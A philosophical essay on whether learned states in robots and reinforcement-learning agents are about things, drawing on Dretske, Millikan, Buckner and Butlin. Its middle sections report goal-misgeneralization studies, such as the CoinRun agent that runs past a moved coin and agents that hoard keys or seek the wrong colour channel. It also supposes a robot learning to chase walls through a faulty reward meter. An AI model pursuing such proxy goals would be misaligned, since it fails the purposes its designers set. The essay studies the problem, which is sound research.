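So a state can perform its function even if the predicted event never happens. But the same is true of a thermostat set to 30 degrees in a room that its heater can't warm above 20, and few people would say that the thermostat is thinking of a warm room. The robot's prediction is also about a real parcel in a real place. A world model needs a suitable structure to represent something that does not exist.

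Suppose the model lists numbered situations and the probability that each leads to each of the others. If it adds a situation only when the robot encounters it, it has no state for a charger in the workshop until the robot finds one there. A model with separate entries for objects and places can combine "charger" with "workshop" without that experience, much as people can think of a unicorn by combining a horse and a horn. States that are predicted but never occur can therefore meet the demand if the robot can form them by recombining parts. This doesn't settle whether the entry we label "charger" stands for the charger or only for electric current.

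Lara Guzman, Hermosillo Valadez and Baeza Mariscal connect prediction with aboutness in "Intentionality and Internal Models in artificial agents", an article in Pragmatics & Cognition (2016). They see two kinds of internal model as a foundation for basic links between sensing and moving. In the usual definitions, these are:

Forward model: present sensation + motor command → predicted sensation

Inverse model: present sensation + desired sensation → motor command

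At the junction, the inverse model would take the robot's present readings and its desire for current and produce a left turn. The forward model would predict that this turn would lead to current. If the charger were missing, the robot would detect the mismatch between this prediction and its actual readings.

The article draws mainly on the philosophers John Dewey and Martin Heidegger and proposes research on intentionality as a basic, practical relation between an agent and its environment. Two internal models could explain how a robot notices that something is missing. But if both models represent only sensations, the robot will notice that the electric current is missing, not that the charger is. The two models alone also don't explain how a robot could keep searching for something its sensors can't detect.

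### Keeping track of one object

Kopp and Gärdenfors, in *Attention as a Minimal Criterion of Intentionality in Robots*, set a lower standard. They propose that a robot has a minimal form of intentionality if it can attend to something, which takes four abilities:

1. It can identify the relevant objects around it.
2. It can select one of them.
3. It can turn its sensors towards that object.
4. It can keep its focus there, even if the object moves.

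They have aboutness in mind, since they cite Brentano on directedness, but they add that their criteria fit Cohen and Levesque's definition of intention as choice with commitment.

Their example of a robot that falls short is R1, an arm that Kopp built to pick Lego bricks off a conveyor belt. One camera detects a brick and makes the arm move towards it. Another, beside the gripper, compares the brick with stored views, each of which triggers a particular turn of the wrist. The two systems have no electronic connection and work together only because moving the arm brings the brick into the second camera's view.

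R1 grasped a single brick in what Kopp and Gärdenfors call a satisfactory number of situations, with bricks arriving at different speeds and angles. If someone moved the brick, the arm followed it, which made R1's behaviour look strongly purposeful. But when two objects were on the belt, R1 often grasped neither. It reacted to whatever its cameras registered and could not treat successive views as views of the same brick.

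Kopp and Gärdenfors argue that attention requires a representation that binds an object's features together. A robot with such a representation can expect a brick to keep its shape and to go on existing while hidden. In an example they take from Sjölander, a snake strikes a mouse by sight or heat, tracks it by smell and finds its head by touch. Even if the mouse dies in front of the snake's eyes, the snake follows the scent trail to find it. A cat, by contrast, will wait outside the hole where a mouse disappeared.

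The cat acts towards something it can't currently perceive. Kopp and Gärdenfors also say that attention can be directed at something that isn't there at all, as when someone looks for chanterelles in a forest that has none. But their criteria begin with identifying objects in the scene, so they don't test for attention to absent objects. A camera that locks on to one face in a crowd might meet all four criteria and still do nothing when the face disappears.

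They did not rebuild R1 with attention, so they have not shown that attention would fix its failures. Their closest positive example is the Vision Car, a robot from Newton Research Labs that collects balls of different values and can drop one to pursue a better one. They say only that it approaches the intentional level.

### Conditions of satisfaction

Tekülve and Schöner (2024), in *Neural Dynamic Principles for an Intentional Embodied Agent*, describe a simulated robot that searches for something it has not yet seen. They group its states by Searle's two directions of fit, separating perceptions, memories and beliefs from desires, plans and actions. They also use his term *condition of satisfaction* for whatever would make a belief true or fulfil an intention. A charger on the left satisfies the belief that one is there. For Searle, reaching the charger satisfies the intention to reach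 it only if the intention caused the robot to get there. If an engineer carried the robot to the charger, the intention would not be satisfied.

Tekülve and Schöner turn this condition into a process inside the robot. Simulated fields of neural activity represent features such as colour and position. At each point x in a field, the activity u changes according to the rule:

τ × rate of change of u(x) = −u(x) + h + input(x) + influence of the other points

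Here τ sets the speed and h is a resting level below zero. Active points excite their close neighbours and inhibit distant ones. Enough input produces a peak, and in some fields the peak outlasts the input because its points keep exciting one another. The robot can therefore stay in a state that represents something it no longer sees.

A perception needs no separate check, because the same peak is both the state and its condition of satisfaction. An intention has to be active before its result exists, so the robot represents the result in another field, which receives a prediction from the intention and input from the senses. When the two match, a new peak forms and switches the intention off. If they don't, a *condition of dissatisfaction* can end the intention instead.

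The robot is a vehicle with an arm. Its virtual world contains small cubes to paint and tall blocks that hold paint. It learns arbitrary rules about how each paint changes each colour, and it has a desire to paint something a particular colour. In one simulation, it needs yellow paint and recalls where it saw a tall yellow block. Its memory also contains a small yellow object and a tall purple one, but only one location matches both cues, tall and yellow, and the robot drives there.

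To apply the paint, the robot needs a cube of a certain colour, but it doesn't remember one. After about 22 seconds, the failed recall activates a condition of dissatisfaction and the robot starts to explore. It finds an object of the right colour, detects that the object is too tall and moves on. When it finds one with the right colour and height, the robot reaches out and paints it. A detector registers that the colour changed during the spraying. This gives the robot some evidence that it caused the change, which is a rough version of Searle's extra requirement.

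The robot's search had a definite target before it found a matching object. Its behaviour also shows how driving to a place differs from looking for an object. The intention to drive ends when the robot's position matches the recalled position, whatever is there, while the visual search succeeds only when the robot finds an object with the right features.

However, a suitable cube did exist, so this run doesn't show what the robot would do in a world without one. The robot looked for its target under one description because its designers had chosen colour and height as features, connected them to the camera and supplied the desired colour. Tekülve and Schöner call the robot's goals "entirely trivial and static".

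### The blue box on the left

The robot at the junction has to learn what to seek. During training, the charger was always the blue box on the left, so the robot would have earned the same reward by seeking the left side, a blue box or electric current.

Zipoli Caiani (2022), in *Intelligence involves intensionality*, argues that we can't explain purposive and flexible behaviour without saying how the agent presents its target. Oedipus married Jocasta as the queen of Thebes, but he wouldn't have married her if he had known she was his mother. The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, whom Zipoli Caiani opposes, think that some agents have "intentionality without intensionality", meaning that they are directed at a target without presenting it in any particular way. For example, a long history of handling stone may have attuned early humans to the features that mattered for making flakes.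 But the robot's history has always combined the left, blue and current, so we can't predict from that history alone what the robot will do when they no longer occur together.

The engineers can tell them apart with two tests. In the first, they swap the blue charger and the parcel. In the second, they remove the parcel and put a dead blue box on the left and a working grey charger on the right.

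| What the robot seeks | Charger and parcel swapped | Dead blue box left, grey charger right |
|---|---|---|
| The left | Left | Left |
| A blue box | Right | Left |
| Current | Right | Right |

Each description predicts a different pair of choices. Engineers can distinguish at most 2ⁿ descriptions with n tests of this kind, so a longer list would need more tests.

In the test with the grey charger, a robot that wants current may go left to the dead blue box because it has learned that blue boxes supply current. It would then look like a robot that wants blue boxes, although it was using blue only as evidence of current. The engineers should therefore wheel the robot to each box and plug it in before the test, so that it learns which one works without choosing a route. If it wants current, it should then turn right at its first choice. A fair devaluation test gives the agent new information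 in the same way.

### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known failure to learn the right description comes from CoinRun. During training, the coin was always beside a wall at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent still ran there after the coin was moved. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) calls this *goal misgeneralization*: an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

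"The end of the level" could itself mean the wall or just as far right as possible. To tell these apart, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and passed through it every time, so "move right" fitted its behaviour better.

The agent also had a *critic*, a component that estimates the value of each situation and guides how the acting component learns. The critic gave its highest values when the agent was touching the wall, and whether the coin was present made no discernible difference. The critic therefore fitted "reach the wall", while the acting component fitted "move right", so there may be no single description under which the whole agent sought its goal.

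Another of their agents treated a means as an end. It earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys, although it could use only half of them.

### What researchers have found since

More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues greatly improved the results by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment, and an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them throughout the level.

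*CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent playing the game of the same name got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was more skilled at avoiding monsters and lava. An agent that kept learning in the new levels without reward went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent got stuck.

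*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a few separating cases may not be enough. Suppose the charger takes the parcel's place on one trip in a hundred. On that trip, turning right would be worth 10 − 1 = 9 and turning left would be worth −3. A robot that always turned left would fall short by 12 on that trip, but by only 0.12 per trip on average. Training that maximises average reward might therefore leave the mistake uncorrected. The paper proves that this can happen whenever separating cases are no more common than the margin of error that training allows.

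Their remedy is to train on the cases where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result, a shortfall they call *regret*. The robot would then meet the moved charger repeatedly until it stopped turning left.

One test of this used a simulated mouse in a maze where the cheese was usually in the corner. Standard training taught the mouse to go to the corner instead of the cheese unless about 10% of training levels put the cheese elsewhere. With the regret-based methods, the mouse learned to go to the cheese when only 1% of levels did so. In a game with keys and chests, one of these methods did worse than standard training because its estimate of the maximum possible reward was inaccurate.

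The remedy assumes that engineers can train the agent on cases where the right and wrong goals call for different behaviour, and can reward it correctly in those cases. If they can't, a proof in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) applies. When both goals call for the same best behaviour throughout training, and the training process may produce any capable agent that behaves that way, it may produce one with the wrong goal.

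An agent may also follow a description that its engineers did not have in mind. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it seemed to be seeking yellow things.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze to find out why. Digital images store colour in separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can detect a yellow line from the red or green channel alone. Offered a green line and a yellow gem, some agents preferred the line and others preferred the gem, although their training differed only in its random seed, which set their initial weights and training levels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute most of this difference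 to which channel each agent relied on.

Their explanation does not account for all of the behaviour. On black backgrounds, an agent's preference between green and red lines explained 56% of the variation in its preference between a yellow gem and a red line. Of 512 agents that learned to find a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. For many of these agents, "seeks a high red value" would have predicted their choices better than "seeks yellow", although "seeks yellow" would have been a natural description.

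The moved coin is still a standard example, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it to explain how AI models can draw the wrong general lessons from training. Newer work tries to predict such mistakes. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses agents from over 100 training pipelines, each in more than 250 new environments, to test whether researchers can predict an agent's behaviour there from how it was trained.

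### Descriptions that never come apart

All these tests need a situation in which the descriptions pick out different things. Langosco and colleagues use a distinction from Amin and Singh to explain when such a situation exists. In *experimental unidentifiability*, two goals, such as reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level, would call for different choices in some situation that hasn't come up yet. In *representational unidentifiability*, two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, so no situation could separate them. For example, if the engineers doubled every reward and penalty in the robot, it would make the same choices everywhere, but this seems to change only the units, not what the robot seeks.

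Other descriptions differ in meaning but always apply to the same things. Suppose the charger carries a triangular sign with three equal sides. On a flat surface, its three angles must be equal too. Someone may believe that the sides are equal without realising that the angles are, so substitution fails and these seem to be different beliefs. Yet the engineers can't show the robot a flat triangle that fits only one of the descriptions.

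The philosopher Robert Stalnaker would deny that the two beliefs differ in content. He identifies a belief's content with the possible situations in which it is true, and these are the same for both descriptions. On his view, someone who accepts only one description is missing something about how the words relate to that content. Zipoli Caiani justifies modes of presentation by the actual and possible patterns of behaviour that they help to explain, so if those patterns are all the same for both beliefs, this argument also gives little reason to separate them.

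But the patterns might differ if something went wrong inside the robots. One robot may recognise the sign by measuring its sides and another by measuring its angles. If the engineers give both robots a faulty length sensor, only the first will start to miss the sign. A critic could object that this shows how each robot recognises the sign, not how it represents the sign. We can recognise a friend by her face or her voice and have the same thought about her either way.

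Jerry Fodor's theory suggests a different test. He held that beliefs involve sentences in an inner language, so a thought about equal sides has a part that stands for sides and should be available for other thoughts. A robot that represents sides should learn more easily to pick out rhombuses, which have equal sides but usually unequal angles, and one that represents angles should learn more easily to pick out rectangles.

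This seems the most promising answer, because choices about other shapes could then be evidence of how the robot represents the triangle. But a robot might be able to represent both sides and angles but use only one of them for the charger's sign. It would then learn both of the other shapes easily, and the engineers would have to try the faulty sensor or examine the robot's internal states.

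## How learning could fix what a state is about

Suppose the engineers find a state inside the robot, B, that comes on whenever a blue box is in its camera's view. When B is on, the robot drives to the box. The engineers still have to explain what makes B about the charger rather than blue boxes or electric current. The robot could choose purposefully even if nobody could answer this question about aboutness. Several philosophers have looked for the answer in how an agent learns.

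### Why a cause is not enough

The simplest proposal is that B is about whatever causes it. *Covariance II* calls this the "crude causal theory", Jerry Fodor's name for the idea that a symbol expresses the property whose instances reliably cause it. Causes do seem to matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* repeats Dennis Stampe's argument about a photograph of one of two identical twins, Judy and Trudy. The photograph looks equally like both, but it is of Judy because she was in front of the camera.

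However, causes alone don't explain how a belief can be wrong. Smoke means fire only in the sense that where there is smoke there is fire, so smoke is never wrong about fire. If B simply meant whatever had caused it, B could never be wrong either, yet beliefs often are.

Fodor gave this difficulty its best-known form, the *disjunction problem*, in 1984. The usual example is a frog. In 1959, Jerome Lettvin and colleagues described cells in the frog's eye that respond to small dark dots moving against a still background. A passing fly or a small metal pellet sets them off, and the frog snaps at both. If the frog's state means "fly", the frog is mistaken about the pellet. But pellets cause the state too, so a causal theory gives no reason to prefer "fly" to "fly or pellet", which would make the frog right both times.

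The robot has the same problem. Suppose someone replaces the charger with a blue storage crate. B comes on and the robot drives to the crate. To say that the robot mistook the crate for a charger, we need a reason to think B means "charger" and not "charger or blue crate", since on the second reading the robot was only unlucky. The light the box reflects and the image on the camera's sensor also help cause B, so it is unclear why B should be about the box rather than one of these.

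One response is to count only the causes that operate in normal conditions. A fox may look like a dog at dusk but not in good light, so a state that only dogs cause in good light could mean "dog" and be wrong when a fox causes it at dusk. This doesn't help with the crate, which looks as blue as the charger in good light. It also doesn't exclude the image on the sensor, which is one of the causes of B in all conditions.

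### A function acquired by learning

B is wrong only when it is applied to something other than what it is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and sees it as a cat. Her state has the paper as its target and "cat" as its content, and she is wrong because the two don't match.

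Similarly, a body part can have a biological function that it fails to perform. The pineal gland's function is to secrete the hormone melatonin, and a gland too damaged to secrete it still has that function. The usual explanation is that natural selection favoured such glands because they secreted melatonin. If B had the function of indicating chargers, it could also keep that function while failing to perform it.

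Fred Dretske argued in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) that learning can give a state a function of this kind. For the robot, his account has three steps:

1. B comes on when a blue box is in view. In this building the blue box is the charger, so B indicates that the charger is there.
2. When B is on and the robot drives to the box, the robot gets a charge. Learning therefore gives B control of the movement.
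3. Learning did this because B indicated the charger. Indicating the charger thereby becomes B's function, and B still has that function on the day it comes on for a crate.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates Dretske's account with a bird that learns to eat red pellets because they taste good. On this account, after the bird has learned this, the state that the pellets cause in its visual system amounts to a belief that red pellets are in front of it.

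Dretske also wanted to show that content helps to explain behaviour. He distinguished a *triggering cause*, which sets off an event, from a *structuring cause*, which explains why one event leads to another. Pressing a doorbell triggers the ring, and the electrician's wiring explains why pressing the button rings the bell. Similarly, B triggers the robot's movement to the box. The fact that B indicated a charger is part of the structuring cause, because it explains how B came to control the wheels.

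Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, argues that Dretske can't explain both definite content and error, because he used "indicates" in two ways. In his earlier work, a state indicates a condition only if the condition is always present when the state is on:

P(condition | state) = 1

This gives a state definite content as long as only one condition is perfectly correlated with it. The state can then be wrong only in surroundings that differ from those in which the agent learned. Buckner objects that animals make mistakes while they are learning, and that they may go on learning all their lives. The objection is weaker for a robot whose training ends on a particular date. But blue boxes and chargers were both perfectly correlated with the robot's state B, so B does not get definite content this way.

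In Dretske's later work, a weaker correlation is enough. Suppose the crate stood in for the charger on 10 of the robot's 1,000 training trips:

P(charger | B) = 990/1,000 = 0.99

P(blue box | B) = 1

B can now mean "charger" and be wrong about the crate, even during training. But B is more closely correlated with blue boxes, so the degree of correlation gives no reason to choose "charger" as its meaning. Buckner makes the same point about a bird whose state indicates, to different degrees, houseflies, flies, prey and small dark specks. Dretske himself saw that a state without a definite function can't be definitely wrong, because anyone can excuse a mistake by redescribing what the state was supposed to indicate.

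Dretske could reply that the correlation that explains the learning determines what the state is about. The robot learned to drive to the box because the box supplied current, and the box's blue colour alone would not have been enough. This seems right, and it implies that the robot is mistaken about the crate. But any other source of current would have had the same effect, so the explanation favours "current here" over "charger". In *Indication and adaptation*, Godfrey-Smith (1992) concludes that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, though he thinks the way it fails points towards a better theory.

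### What the users of a state need

Ruth Millikan's theory puts much less weight on correlation. Polo Camacho and Symons (2021) note in *Millikan's biological explanation of mental representation* that her theory is based on evolutionary history, unlike most accounts of content. She distinguishes the *producer* of a representation from its *consumer*, the system that uses it. What the representation is about depends on what the consumer needs to succeed.

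*Teleosemantics* applies this distinction to monkeys that give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Monkeys run into the trees when they hear the leopard call, look up when they hear the eagle call, and look down when they hear the snake call. Running into a tree helps a monkey survive if there is a leopard nearby, so the leopard call is true if there is a leopard nearby, whatever made the caller give it.

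In the frog, the consumer is the system that catches and swallows things. This system has helped frogs survive when it caught food, so the state is about food and is wrong about the pellet. The state could be wrong most of the time and still be about food. According to *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, Millikan rejects the idea that statistically normal conditions fix content because the statistically normal causes of a sign are too varied. A red face, for example, may be a sign of sunburn, exertion or overheating.

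The robot has no evolutionary history, but learning can take the place of natural selection. B's consumer is the system that drives the robot to the box and docks it. In the past, this system succeeded when the box supplied current, so B is wrong about the crate, which supplies none. B would still mean the same if so many crates were added to the building that nine in ten blue boxes supplied no current. On Dretske's account, it would be hard to say which correlation mattered once learning resumed.

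Success also required a clear corridor and a working battery, but it would be odd if B were about these too. A defender can answer that the corridor and battery help with every charging trip, whatever box is in view, whereas B is useful only because it distinguishes places that supply current from places that don't. This doesn't settle whether B is about chargers or sources of current, because the docking system can use either. According to PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content*, the main objection to such theories is that they can't assign definite functions, and their defenders disagree about how to answer it.

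The objection seems less serious here than it did for the crude causal theory. Even if B means only "source of current", it is still about something outside the robot, and it can be wrong because there may be no such source. But the robot has no reason to distinguish a charger from a live cable.

Learning strengthened B's link with the wheels because driving to the box raised the reward, which leads to the more worrying suggestion that B is only about reward. But learning strengthens every link because it raises reward, so reward doesn't distinguish what B does from what any other state does. B's particular contribution to reward was to lead the robot to current. Biologists similarly say that the heart's function is to pump blood, although hearts spread because they helped animals to reproduce, as eyes and kidneys did.

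### Goals for some learners and not others

If learning can fix content, it matters which kind is needed. Butlin tests Dretske's account with AlexNet, a neural network that sorts images into 1,000 categories. It was trained by *supervised learning*, in which the system receives the correct answer after each attempt and adjusts itself to come closer next time. If a pattern of activity in AlexNet correlates with pictures of pandas, training connects the pattern to the output "panda" because of this correlation, so AlexNet satisfies Dretske's conditions for agency. Butlin thinks this shows the conditions are too weak, because AlexNet doesn't pursue anything.

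A reinforcement learning system receives a reward and its next input but, unlike AlexNet, is not given the correct output. Its outputs also affect what it encounters next, whereas AlexNet receives the same pictures regardless of its outputs. A reinforcement learner can therefore come to choose an output because it makes a later reward possible, even if it brings no immediate reward. Butlin proposes that a system is an agent if it produces outputs selectively because of a learning process that is sensitive to this kind of instrumental value.

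The robot meets this condition only if its task has more than one step. In the simplest version, it chooses left or right, gets its reward and starts again in the same situation. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after slot machines, and Butlin says that systems for solving such problems are not generally agents. In the building with the longer corridor, the robot has to enter the corridor and pass the doorway before it gets any current. If it learns to do so, it has learned to exploit the effects of its own moves. Model-free and model-based robots can both learn this, so some systems that Butlin counts as agents do not satisfy the decision-based account.

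Butlin then uses the difference to separate goals from functions. In both kinds of training, feedback preserves some features of the system and changes others, and the preserved features can acquire functions. Not everything that persists because of its effects has a function. For example, a leaking hose may go unrepaired because its fumes poison everyone who comes to fix it, but poisoning people isn't the leak's function. Butlin follows Nicholas Shea in holding that learning from feedback, like natural selection, does create functions. A goal belongs to a whole system and requires learning that uses information about how actions lead to later inputs and rewards. A heart or an image classifier can have a function without a goal.

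On the same grounds, he argued in 2022 that language models that have learned only to predict the next word are not agents. Developers now also train many models by reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks, and his argument doesn't rule out that those models are agents.

Butlin says that his paper isn't concerned with representations, and having a goal in his sense doesn't make any state about anything. His example also shows that, on Dretske's account, content depends mostly on learning and little on choice. AlexNet's pattern meets the conditions for being about pandas, although AlexNet never acts to produce an outcome.

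Conversely, an agent can have several states that have content but no common purpose. The agent that ran past the coin had a critic that favoured the wall and an acting component that just moved right. In *Representation and Agency*, a summary from April 2026, Shea argues that accounts of agency based on real internal representations should require some coherence among those representations. An agent needs to weigh its goals consistently, or one action may undo what another achieved. Accounts based on behaviour already require this coherence, because they attribute goals only where the behaviour forms a coherent pattern.

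### The enactivist denial

All these accounts of content assume that states like B represent something. Radical enactivists deny that skilled action needs representations. Hutto and Myin say that a person who chases and grasps a swirling leaf directs her actions at the leaf without representing it. They argue that nobody has satisfactorily explained how states with content drive action. They would instead explain her skill by how she re-enacts earlier responses.

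*From Fly Detectors to Action Control* (2022) answers that reinforcement learning can explain such actions in terms of representations, and Rusanen and colleagues make the case at greater length. They argue that re-enactment might be enough for a fly, but a person has many possible movements and a changing environment, so she has to try new actions and anticipate their results. In reinforcement learning, value estimates stand in for rewards the agent has not yet received, and a forward model stands in for the situations its actions would lead to.

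They think that enactivists, like many philosophers, have taken the cells in the frog's eye as their model of a representation. Those cells respond to a stimulus that is already there. A prediction can't be a response to its object in this way, because the predicted event may never happen. These states also have a different purpose, which is to help the agent maximise reward. Nothing in the training requires them to describe the world accurately.

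This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that representations must be like perceptions, but it is less effective against the demand for an account of content. An enactivist could accept every step of the robot's calculation and still ask what makes one of the numbers about a future event rather than just a useful link in a causal chain. Rusanen and colleagues concede that no existing philosophical account is adequate for representations of this kind.

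Their answer also leaves out the charger. In their view, a value estimate represents expected reward, and the reward a monkey gets from a grapefruit is something like pleasure, not the grapefruit or its sugar. A forward model represents the algorithm's "synthetic environment", the set of states that the algorithm's formal description specifies. They say that even if those states represent the real building, it doesn't follow that the forward model does, because a model can represent a state without representing what that state represents.

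That blocks one argument that the forward model is about the charger, but it doesn't show that the model isn't about the charger. They also accept that a robot often succeeds in real tasks only if its synthetic environment corresponds well enough to the physical one. Millikan's theory uses facts of this kind. If the robot's predictions have guided it successfully because they matched the location of a real source of current, she has a reason to say that they are about that source.

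### Correcting the mistake

For Buckner, a state is roughly about whatever the agent's learning would make that state track better after failed predictions. His definition applies to a state N that currently indicates a set of features F in an environment E. N's content is the property F+ that properly functioning error-correction learning would probably make N indicate better in E, if it changed N at all.

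A much simpler learner than Buckner's own example shows how this could work in the robot. Suppose B predicts current by adding up weights for two features, the blue colour and a small green light that only working chargers have. After training, blue has a weight of 0.9 and the light has 0.1, because the colour is easier to see. A blue crate with no light therefore produces a prediction of 0.9. No current flows, and the robot corrects the weight with a learning rate of 0.2. It then visits a working charger:

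After the crate: blue = 0.9 + 0.2 × (0 − 0.9) = 0.72

After the charger: blue = 0.72 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.76, and light = 0.1 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.14

If the robot keeps visiting both, the weight of blue falls towards 0 and the weight of the light rises towards 1. Learning was moving B towards tracking working chargers all along, so on Buckner's view B was already about them when the crate activated it, and the robot made a mistake.

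A robot that could detect only blue would never learn which boxes were dead. If half of them were, its prediction would stay near 0.5 for every box. The frog has the same limitation if, as some research suggests, it never learns to ignore pellets. Fodor observed that people also swat at things that aren't flies, but they can recover from the error, while frogs will go on snapping at pellets forever. Buckner concludes that the frog's state lacks this more ambitious kind of content. On Millikan's theory, the frog is wrong about every pellet even though it can never discover the error.

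The theory may seem circular, since the robot apparently needs to know what B means before it can tell that B is wrong. Buckner answers with the example of a plastic duck. An animal that takes it for a duck expects quacking and feathers, and learns from their absence that something is wrong. It can do this without knowing what its state will eventually track, but it needs states that register quacking and feathers. Buckner assumes that these already have a simpler content, which they get from evolution or basic learning. His theory therefore builds on accounts like Dretske's and can't replace them entirely.

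It does offer a way to distinguish the charger from current. The robot in the example corrects B only when it gets no current, so it would not correct B if it found a live cable instead of a charger. Buckner's example is a network that predicts its whole stream of inputs. Its middle layer is too small to store every regularity, so it has to group features that occur together and separate those that predict different things. A robot with such a network would predict a casing, a socket and a hum as well as current, so a bare cable would produce prediction errors. The more an agent predicts about an object besides the reward it gives, the more definite the content of the agent's states can be. This is the best reason so far to think that prediction contributes to aboutness as well as to purposeful choice.

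Buckner supports his approach with an experiment on ravens that he published with Thomas Bugnyar and Stephan Reber in 2016. Ravens hide food differently when another raven is watching. Sceptics had long argued that animals in such studies might respond only to the direction of another animal's gaze, without representing that it can see. The researchers first taught ravens to watch through a peephole as an experimenter hid food, and then to steal it. The ravens then hid food while the peephole was open and a loudspeaker played the sounds of another raven. They hid it as they did when they could see another raven watching, although there was no gaze to follow. Buckner argues that they could extend the state to a new cue because the state was about seeing. Not every sceptic accepts this, but his account did suggest an experiment, and engineers could run a similar one on the robot. They could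 teach it that working chargers hum, and check whether it uses the hum to find a charger that isn't blue.

Content also depends on what the agent is likely to encounter. When Buckner's three-year-old daughter saw a tiger, she called it a "big kitty". He says her concept was about cats, because children who make this mistake usually go on to separate cats from tigers. He accepts that in other surroundings the same concept might have come to track tigers, or split in two. Likewise, B could be about chargers in one building and about boxes with green lights in another, even if the robot's experiences so far had been the same in both.

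### Whose function it is

The engineers chose the robot's reward, so B's function may seem to come from their intentions. A theory of original intentionality can't rely on a function that depends on somebody's intentions, since intentions are already about something. Dretske wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible because whatever is artificial isn't a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had discussed learning in artificial networks five years earlier.

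AlexNet's function does seem borrowed from the people who labeled every picture. The robot's engineers specified a reward for current, but nobody told the robot that blue boxes were worth driving to. B acquired its role through what happened in the corridor, and the engineers may not have known that B existed.

Suppose the engineers want the robot to charge, but they connect the reward to a faulty meter that also jumps when the robot bumps into a wall. The robot learns to look for walls. The state that guides it now has the function of indicating walls, which nobody intended, so the function can't just be a copy of the engineers' purpose. The engineers still built the meter and the learning rule, but natural selection produced the corresponding parts of an animal, and the animal didn't choose what it would find rewarding either. Unlike the engineers, natural selection had no intentions, but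 it isn't obvious why this should matter to the content of a state that neither of them specified. John Searle would still deny that any of this gives the robot aboutness of its own.

### The same numbers without the history

Donald Davidson imagined in 1987 that lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, creates an exact copy of him. As *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* explains, the copy has no ancestors and no history of learning, so theories that base content on such a history imply that none of its states is about anything. On these theories, the copy would walk into Davidson's house and greet his friends but have no beliefs about them, which many people find hard to accept.

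Some defenders reply that theories of content are about real creatures and needn't fit imaginary ones. This is less convincing for robots, because a disk error could in principle write exactly the numbers that another robot took months to learn. Engineers also copy trained systems and switch off their learning all the time. The accounts give different answers in these cases:

| Robot | Content from past learning | Content from future correction |
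|---|---|---|
| Trained, still learning | Yes | Yes |
| Trained, learning switched off | Yes | No |
| Copy of a trained robot, still learning | Probably | Yes |
| Same numbers by accident, still learning | No | Probably |

The copied robot probably counts as having a history, because the engineers copied its numbers from a robot in which those numbers had worked. How Buckner's theory applies to the accidental robot is less certain than it seems. His definition mentions "properly functioning" learning, and if proper functioning depends on history, the accidental robot lacks proper functioning too.

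Butlin accepts that a chance copy of a person would not at first be an agent. He says the same of a system that learns by supervised training to imitate a reinforcement learner, even if it behaves identically. The imitator's learning was never sensitive to what its outputs would achieve. But he counts a trained system as an agent even after its learning has stopped, because its past learning still explains what it does.

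Switching off the robot's learning is as much a problem for Buckner's account as the chance copy is for Dretske's. If the engineers disable learning overnight, B loses its forward-looking content, although the robot will drive to the same boxes the next morning. B can still have the simpler kind of content that Buckner allows, but by his standard the robot no longer mistakes the crate for a charger.

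Both consequences are easier to accept if content is meant to explain more than the next action. The trained robot and the accidental one would both turn left, but only the trained robot would do so because B led it to current in the past. A robot that can still learn will stop visiting crates, while one whose learning is off will keep visiting them. Once the accidental robot has made enough successful trips, it will have its own history, and what B indicated on those trips will start to explain why B controls the wheels.

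## What trained agents represent inside

The last section supposed that the engineers had found the state B inside the robot. In a real trained network they would find a very large set of unlabeled numbers, and they might doubt that the robot needs any internal model of its building. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent can behave intelligently by sensing and reacting. If he was right, successful choice is poor evidence of aboutness. But if some kinds of success are impossible without knowledge of how the world works, a robot's choices could show that it contains at least the information needed to form states about its building.

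### Recovering a world model from choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a theorem that counts against Brooks. Their world models predict the effects of actions, though other researchers, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out, also use the term for video generators and learned simulators. The theorem assumes the following:

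- *Environment.* There is a finite number of states, the agent can get from any of them to any other, and the probabilities of moving between them never change. The agent always sees which state it is in and has at least two actions.
- *Goals.* The agent accepts goals made of steps, such as "reach the charger, then return to the junction", and goals that offer alternatives. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of steps in its longest alternative.
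- *Competence.* For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The agent's policy involves no randomness.

The theorem assumes nothing about the agent's design or training. It concludes that the policy alone determines an estimate, P̂, of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error has a limit:

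|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If the left corridor is open with probability 0.9 and a robot has δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.14 when the robot can handle goals of depth 11, and at most 0.045 when it can handle goals of depth 101.

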